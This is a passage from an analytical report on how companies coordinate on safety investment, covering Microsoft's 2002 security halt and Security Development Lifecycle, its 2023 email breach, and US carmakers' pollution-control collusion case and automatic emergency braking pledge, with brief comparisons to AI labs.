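Microsoft had already tried a smaller halt. In late 2001, a group of 1,000 to 2,000 people working on part of .NET stopped everything except security work until they were satisfied that the product was safe to ship. Steve Lipner, who ran the Windows halt, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that his team drew up its plan in December and got approval from fairly senior managers. The plan therefore came before the memo, though Lipner thought it took the wider initiative to get every development group to do security work.

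In the last week of January, about four trainers taught some 8,500 people to write and test secure code, in ten sessions. From February 1, Windows staff worked only on security. They began with threat models, which list what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and what defenses are in place. They then reviewed code and attacked their own product, and a named developer had to approve each file in Windows. They found half of the bugs through the threat models.

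Microsoft has given several figures for the size of the halt. In July 2002, Gates wrote that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped work, and that the halt was expected to take 30 days but took nearly twice as long and cost over $100 million (*CRN's Gates Issues Security Progress Report (2002)*). The company's April 2003 account gives more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks, including the training. The lower number of engineers seems more reliable, because Gates repeated it in 2003 and it matches Lipner's account of the training.

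The $100 million cost looks low. Spread over 8,500 people for two months, it comes to about $12,000 each, or roughly $70,000 a year, which would barely cover an engineer's salary, let alone office space and equipment. It also leaves out any sales Microsoft lost through delay. *Gates Memo* gives a broader total of more than $200 million for Windows security in 2002. That was nearly 5 percent of the roughly $4.3 billion a year Microsoft then reported spending on research and development, and it excludes security work on other products. The teams behind Office, the SQL Server database and several other products held their own halts of one to two months.

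The most visible effect was a late product. Microsoft had planned to ship its next server operating system, eventually called Windows Server 2003, by the end of 2001, but had already postponed it to the first half of 2002. At the end of February, the company postponed it again, to the second half of the year, and gave the security work as one reason (Galli, 2002, *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*). MCPmag's *News Analysis* (2002) called this the first tangible proof that the initiative was more than hype. But Directions on Microsoft (2002) suspected other development problems, and the product slipped once more before its release on April 24, 2003. It was about 16 months late in all, and the halt accounted for two of those months. Fixing the problems found during the halt must have caused some of the remaining delay, but security can't explain the delay announced before the halt.

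The halt was less risky for Microsoft than it would have been for most companies. A rival couldn't win over many desktop users in two months, so in terms of the two-lab game, the payoff from being careful alone was unusually high. The AI labs that paused training in 2026 had much closer competitors.

### Making the checks routine

To keep the checks going after the halt, Microsoft turned them into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps that a product team must complete as it designs, writes and releases software. Senior managers authorised it in 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it worked.

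A product team first got an adviser from Microsoft's central security team. During design, the product team built threat models and cut the number of features exposed to attack. While writing the code, it scanned for known kinds of error, had people review the code, and fed the program deliberately malformed data to see what broke. Once the program was complete, the team held a shorter version of the 2002 halt. Two to six months before release, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. If the review found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to correct whatever had let them through, as well as the flaws.

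The rules covered any software that would handle personal data, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. Michael Howard, one of the lifecycle's designers, estimated that this included about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped. Games for very young children were exempt. Engineers also had to take security training every year.

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle required each product team to do whatever threat modelling and testing its product needed, rather than spend a set share of its budget, so the cost rose with the product's complexity. In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner (2019) credits the lifecycle's success largely to a central team that focused on helping developers instead of measuring their compliance.

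### Did it work?

Microsoft published early results in 2005. It mainly compared the number of serious security bulletins, the notices that accompany its fixes, for the last server system written before the halt and the first one released after it. Naraine (2005) gives the counts in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

| Bulletins | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 62 | 24 |
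| All Microsoft products, 2002 and 2004 | 72 | 45 |

Such bulletin counts are weak evidence. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and in October 2003 Microsoft began issuing most of its bulletins once a month, which made it natural to group fixes together. Announcing 12 fixes in four bulletins instead of 12 cuts the count by two-thirds without making the software safer. The count also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Microsoft rated the severity of the older bulletins itself, retroactively, because it had no formal rating system when Windows 2000 came out.

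The bulletin counts also don't track harm. Microsoft issued more bulletins in 2002 than in either of the next two years, but Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows flaws, called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), because it had no worm to match those of 2001. Two worms then spread in 2003 through flaws that each added one bulletin to the count. Slammer spread around the world in January because many customers hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had released months earlier. In August, Blaster exploited a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, whose code had just been through the halt.

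Lipner and Howard thought it premature to claim that the lifecycle made software safer. Their best evidence that it did is Microsoft's web server, IIS. Fixes for the old version had arrived almost weekly, according to Gartner, but the new version needed only one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default. Combining several fixes into one bulletin can't explain a drop that large. However, Microsoft had also completely redesigned IIS, as Pescatore had demanded, and stopped turning it on automatically, so code review was only one of the causes.

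### How the practice spread

Microsoft wanted other software companies to copy its security practices because attackers could still get into a Windows computer through another company's program, and customers might blame Microsoft. It published its training book, *Writing Secure Code*, and said it hoped to share its methods even with competitors. In 2007, it founded SAFECode, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on secure development, with EMC, Juniper Networks, SAP and Symantec. Microsoft put the lifecycle online in 2008. Lipner later became SAFECode's executive director.

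Adobe is one of the clearer cases of a company imitating Microsoft. After attackers had repeatedly exploited flaws in its Reader program, Adobe announced in May 2009 that it would re-examine old code and release fixes every quarter, on the same day of the month as Microsoft. Like Microsoft, Adobe acted after attacks on its own products. Microsoft's example probably sped up Adobe's response by giving it a plan to copy, but doesn't seem to have been the reason for it.

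Companies also began to compare their practices. The Building Security In Maturity Model is a survey that started in 2009 with nine companies, including Microsoft, Google and Adobe, and later grew to more than 100. Interviewers record which of about 100 security activities a company carries out, and the company can then see how many of its peers do each one. A manager who learns that most similar firms build threat models has an argument for building them too. Companies volunteer to take part, so they are probably more careful than the average software maker. A company can also be recorded as doing an activity that it does badly.

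### Security as a share of technology spending

Many companies judge their security by the percentage of their technology budget that they spend on it. Gartner, which sells comparisons of this spending, put the average at 5.6 percent in 2016, with companies ranging from about 1 to 13 percent.

An average like this can become the level companies are expected to meet. A security chief who gets 3 percent can show the board that others spend nearly twice as much, and directors worry about explaining the gap after a break-in. The survey creates the first of Bicchieri's two expectations by showing what others do, and the fear of blame creates the second. AI labs have no equivalent survey of safety spending.

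Gartner itself warned in 2016 that the figure could be a misleading guide to a company's security, since a company can spend as much as its peers but on the wrong things. Like an AI lab's safety share, the percentage also depends on the denominator, so a company can raise it just by cutting its other technology spending.

For a software maker, the figure can leave out the most important security work. Microsoft's biggest security expense in 2002 was the time of engineers who normally developed Windows, which an accountant would probably have recorded as product development. An average also shows only what companies spend, which may be too little everywhere, and it gives firms that spend more an excuse to cut. If one company spends 4 percent, an equally large one spends 8, and both move to the average, their combined spending stays the same.

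### The 2023 break-in

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and private experts, investigated major cyberattacks for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in "should never have occurred".

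The hackers had a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But that year the company stopped replacing such keys by hand, after doing so had contributed to a large outage. It hadn't finished building a system to replace them automatically. A second flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts open government and business accounts. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, which it could do only because it paid extra for detailed activity logs. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

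The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that the company had given security investment too little priority. It quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". The board compared Microsoft's safeguards, not its budget, with those of Google, Amazon and Oracle, and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its login systems after Chinese hackers attacked it in 2009. This kind of comparison is more useful than a budget percentage because it shows which protections are missing and that a competitor can afford them.

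The decline had probably begun years earlier. In 2014, Microsoft closed its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff to other departments. Microsoft kept the lifecycle, but it focused on whether software was ready for release, while the company's business was moving to online services that it had to run securely every day. Letting an old key stay in use was a failure of that daily work. A company can therefore keep following a safety procedure while the risks shift to work that the procedure barely covers.

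### Microsoft's second attempt

Microsoft had announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. The board wanted more, and suggested that Microsoft consider giving security improvements priority over new features, much as it had in 2002. In May 2024, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff almost the same message as Gates had. He told them to "Do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority, as CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* reported.

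In 2024, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. It also promised weekly oversight by top executives and set verifiable targets, such as keeping all security logs for at least two years (Microsoft, 2024). The pay rule had a limited effect on chief executive Satya Nadella in its first year. He asked for a cut to one part of his pay because of the security failures, but his total pay rose by more than $30 million (Fortune, 2024).

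In September 2024, Microsoft put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, four times the number who stopped work in 2002. That is a large commitment even if the company counted generously. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Joyce, a member of the board, wrote that he had seen significant effort to replace outdated systems. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the commitment lasts, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

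## Carmakers between an agreement to hold back and a joint deadline

Carmakers in the United States have coordinated both to delay safety spending and to commit to it. In 1969, the Justice Department accused them of secretly agreeing to delay pollution controls. Twenty carmakers publicly agreed in 2016 to make automatic emergency braking standard by a fixed date. These systems apply the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted.

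### The smog case

The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution controls. In January 1969, it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation since 1953 to slow the work, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

The Justice Department alleged that carmakers had agreed to delay fitting a part that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed the part, its rivals could use it without paying royalties, and it cost the buyer $5 to $10. Carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the department said they could have done so a year earlier. At roughly 7 million cars a year, the delay would have avoided $35 million to $70 million in costs. The department also alleged that executives had falsely called exhaust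 controls "technologically impossible" for the 1966 models, and had relented only because outside firms developed similar devices.

In the original two-lab game, firms spend little on safety even without an agreement. Carmakers may have wanted an agreement to hold back because the first company to fit a device would have shown regulators that it worked, and regulators could then have required it on every car.

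The government never proved its case in court. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), several states and cities wanted an admission that would help them claim damages, but the carmakers refused to settle on those terms. In a later damages case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

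The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to take joint positions before regulators on safety and emission standards. In 1981, the Justice Department tried to let the settlement lapse, but the judge ruled that the department had skipped the required procedure, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

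The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the earlier order with a narrower one for five years. It still barred carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls, to restrict each other's choice of installation dates, or to withhold their own views from regulators. It allowed them to do lawful joint research and file joint statements. Chrysler had warned in 1969 that the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution, and the 1982 order largely met that concern.

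The European Commission made a similar distinction in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning. The three had agreed on tank sizes for the cleaning fluid and assured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The Commission did not object to their agreement on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

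Rival companies take less legal risk when they study a safety technology together than when they agree on how little of it to use. Discussing costs is riskier if the companies then coordinate their installation dates or what they tell regulators. AI labs face a similar problem under competition law.

### When safety began to sell

Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards in its 1956 cars, and Chevrolet outsold it that year. Many car executives concluded that safety didn't sell, although one year's sales were weak evidence for this. In 1965, General Motors told a Senate hearing that it had spent about $1.25 million on safety research the year before, which was about 0.07 percent of its $1.7 billion profit that year.

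Later that year, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he blamed carmakers for designs that made crashes more likely and more deadly. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. A carmaker could no longer undercut its rivals by leaving out a required feature.

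Carmakers resisted one such requirement, for automatic crash protection such as airbags, for more than a decade. In 1970, the federal regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered them to provide it from 1973. They objected to the cost and questioned whether airbags were reliable, and successive governments postponed, revised and finally cancelled the requirement. Insurers, who paid for many of the injuries, went to court. In 1983, the Supreme Court remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and ruled the cancellation unlawful.

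A new rule phased in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, had long opposed airbags, but by 1990 the company was putting driver's-side airbags in its American-built cars and advertising them. Congress then required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 model year, 28 years after the first order. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

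Crash ratings let buyers compare cars. In 1979, NHTSA began publishing results from tests that drove cars into a barrier at 35 mph. It replaced the technical scores with stars in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, started rating cars in 1995 with a 40 mph test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier.

Cars with better ratings do tend to protect their drivers better in real crashes. In a 1994 study for NHTSA, Charles Kahane examined head-on collisions between a car with a good score and one with a poor score. Belted drivers of the better-scoring cars were 20 to 25 percent less likely to die. Because both drivers were in the same collision, differences in how often or where people drove couldn't explain the result. IIHS found a larger gap with its own test: drivers of cars rated good were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal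 crash than drivers of cars rated poor. But both organisations were evaluating their own ratings.

A test that IIHS introduced in 2012 provides better evidence that ratings changed designs. In this test, only the outer edge of the car's front on the driver's side hits the barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three rated good or acceptable. Carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016, IIHS ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Some companies had improved the driver's side much more than the passenger side.

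It is harder to tell whether ratings raise sales, because well-rated cars are often newer and better in other ways. Carmakers' lobbying suggests that they think ratings matter to buyers. In 2025, their trade group argued that new requirements for NHTSA's ratings allowed too little time for design changes and would leave very few vehicles with top marks. NHTSA postponed the requirements from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, as The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reported. The delay also shows that carmakers can influence how the regulator awards ratings.

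### Twenty carmakers and a date

NHTSA and IIHS began arranging the emergency-braking agreement in 2015. By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market had joined, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016). They promised to make the braking systems standard on virtually all new cars by the reporting year that began on September 1, 2022. To keep the promise, a company had to make them standard on more than 95 percent of the light vehicles, excluding the heaviest models, that it made for the American market that year.

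Each year, every carmaker reported the share of its vehicles fitted with automatic emergency braking, and IIHS published the results. Its announcements, from *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* to *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), give these totals.

| Production year ending in August | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
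|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers that had met the target, out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

Tesla and Mercedes-Benz were the first to fulfill the automatic emergency braking pledge, followed by Audi and Volvo. All four sell mostly expensive cars. In the year to August 2020, five companies still fitted the systems to less than half their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, increased the share of its vehicles with the systems from 43 percent in 2021 to more than 95 percent a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche made large increases in the final year, while Kia needed only a small one.

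Some of this would have happened without the agreement, because the technology was getting cheaper and IIHS had already begun rewarding it in its ratings. But several companies made their biggest increases just before the deadline, which suggests that it influenced them.

The systems prevent many crashes. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without them. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 percent less often than cars with neither system. Cars that also had automatic braking did so 50 percent less often than cars with neither, and such crashes with injuries fell by 56 percent. Buyers often chose these early systems as options, so part of the difference may be because careful drivers were more likely to buy them. The figures cover only rear-end crashes, and most road deaths happen in other kinds.

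### Did the agreement delay a stronger rule?

Consumer groups petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 to make automatic braking compulsory. They argued that a voluntary agreement would be weaker than a rule and impossible to enforce. NHTSA rejected the petition a year later. It had estimated that the agreement would make the systems standard three years sooner than a rule could, and IIHS calculated that the earlier adoption would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

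The critics were right that the standard was weak. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph would pass but still hit the obstacle with 36 percent of its original kinetic energy. The agreement also didn't require cars to detect pedestrians.

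Congress ordered a compulsory standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

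NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, or about $23 a vehicle if Americans buy 15.5 million a year.

NHTSA made minor changes to the requirements in November 2024 but rejected most of the carmakers' requests, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, went to court in January 2025. The group argues that existing technology can't practicably meet the standard and that cars would brake unpredictably, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule.

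On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency was also concerned that some vehicles might fail the standard and become illegal to sell. It is asking for comments on unnecessary braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so it could still weaken them.

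Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the industry already had more than five years to comply. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, also finds it confounding that the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. If the rule would save 360 lives a year and no carmaker complied early, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths. The actual number should be smaller, since carmakers will keep improving their systems. The technical concerns are also plausible, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash.

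The agreement probably did some of what each side claimed. It brought basic braking systems to ordinary cars years before a rule would likely have required them, but it gave the regulator a reason to put off tougher requirements. Drivers benefited sooner than pedestrians, whom the agreement left out.

### Why the carmakers kept their promise

No law required OpenAI to make its compute pledge or the carmakers to make their agreement, but outsiders could check the carmakers' promise much more easily. IIHS can buy a car and test whether it has automatic braking. According to *IIHS, Consumer Reports*, an article on the car-shopping site Cars.com, Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, also helped monitor the promises.

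The calculation was also simple, because every carmaker used the same denominator, the number of vehicles it produced for the American market in a given 12-month period. If production doubled, the number of vehicles that needed the system doubled too, whereas OpenAI's pledge didn't grow with the company.

The deadline limited excuses. OpenAI could say in 2024 that most of the promised compute would come later, but no carmaker could say the same of its promise after August 2023. The yearly counts let journalists and customers see which carmakers were behind while there was still time to catch up. Each carmaker could also see from them that its rivals were spending the money too, which made the promise less of a competitive risk.

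If carmakers had missed the target, NHTSA could have written a rule, although it had recently declined to do so. That threat became more credible in November 2021, when Congress ordered a standard. Eight carmakers had not yet met the target then, and all of them did so within two years. But carmakers plan features years ahead, so the new law can't have caused much of that progress.

The promise was also fairly cheap to keep. Many companies already sold automatic braking as an option, buyers could see its value, and the promise called for only modest performance. But the industry sued when the government required systems that work at highway speeds and in the dark.
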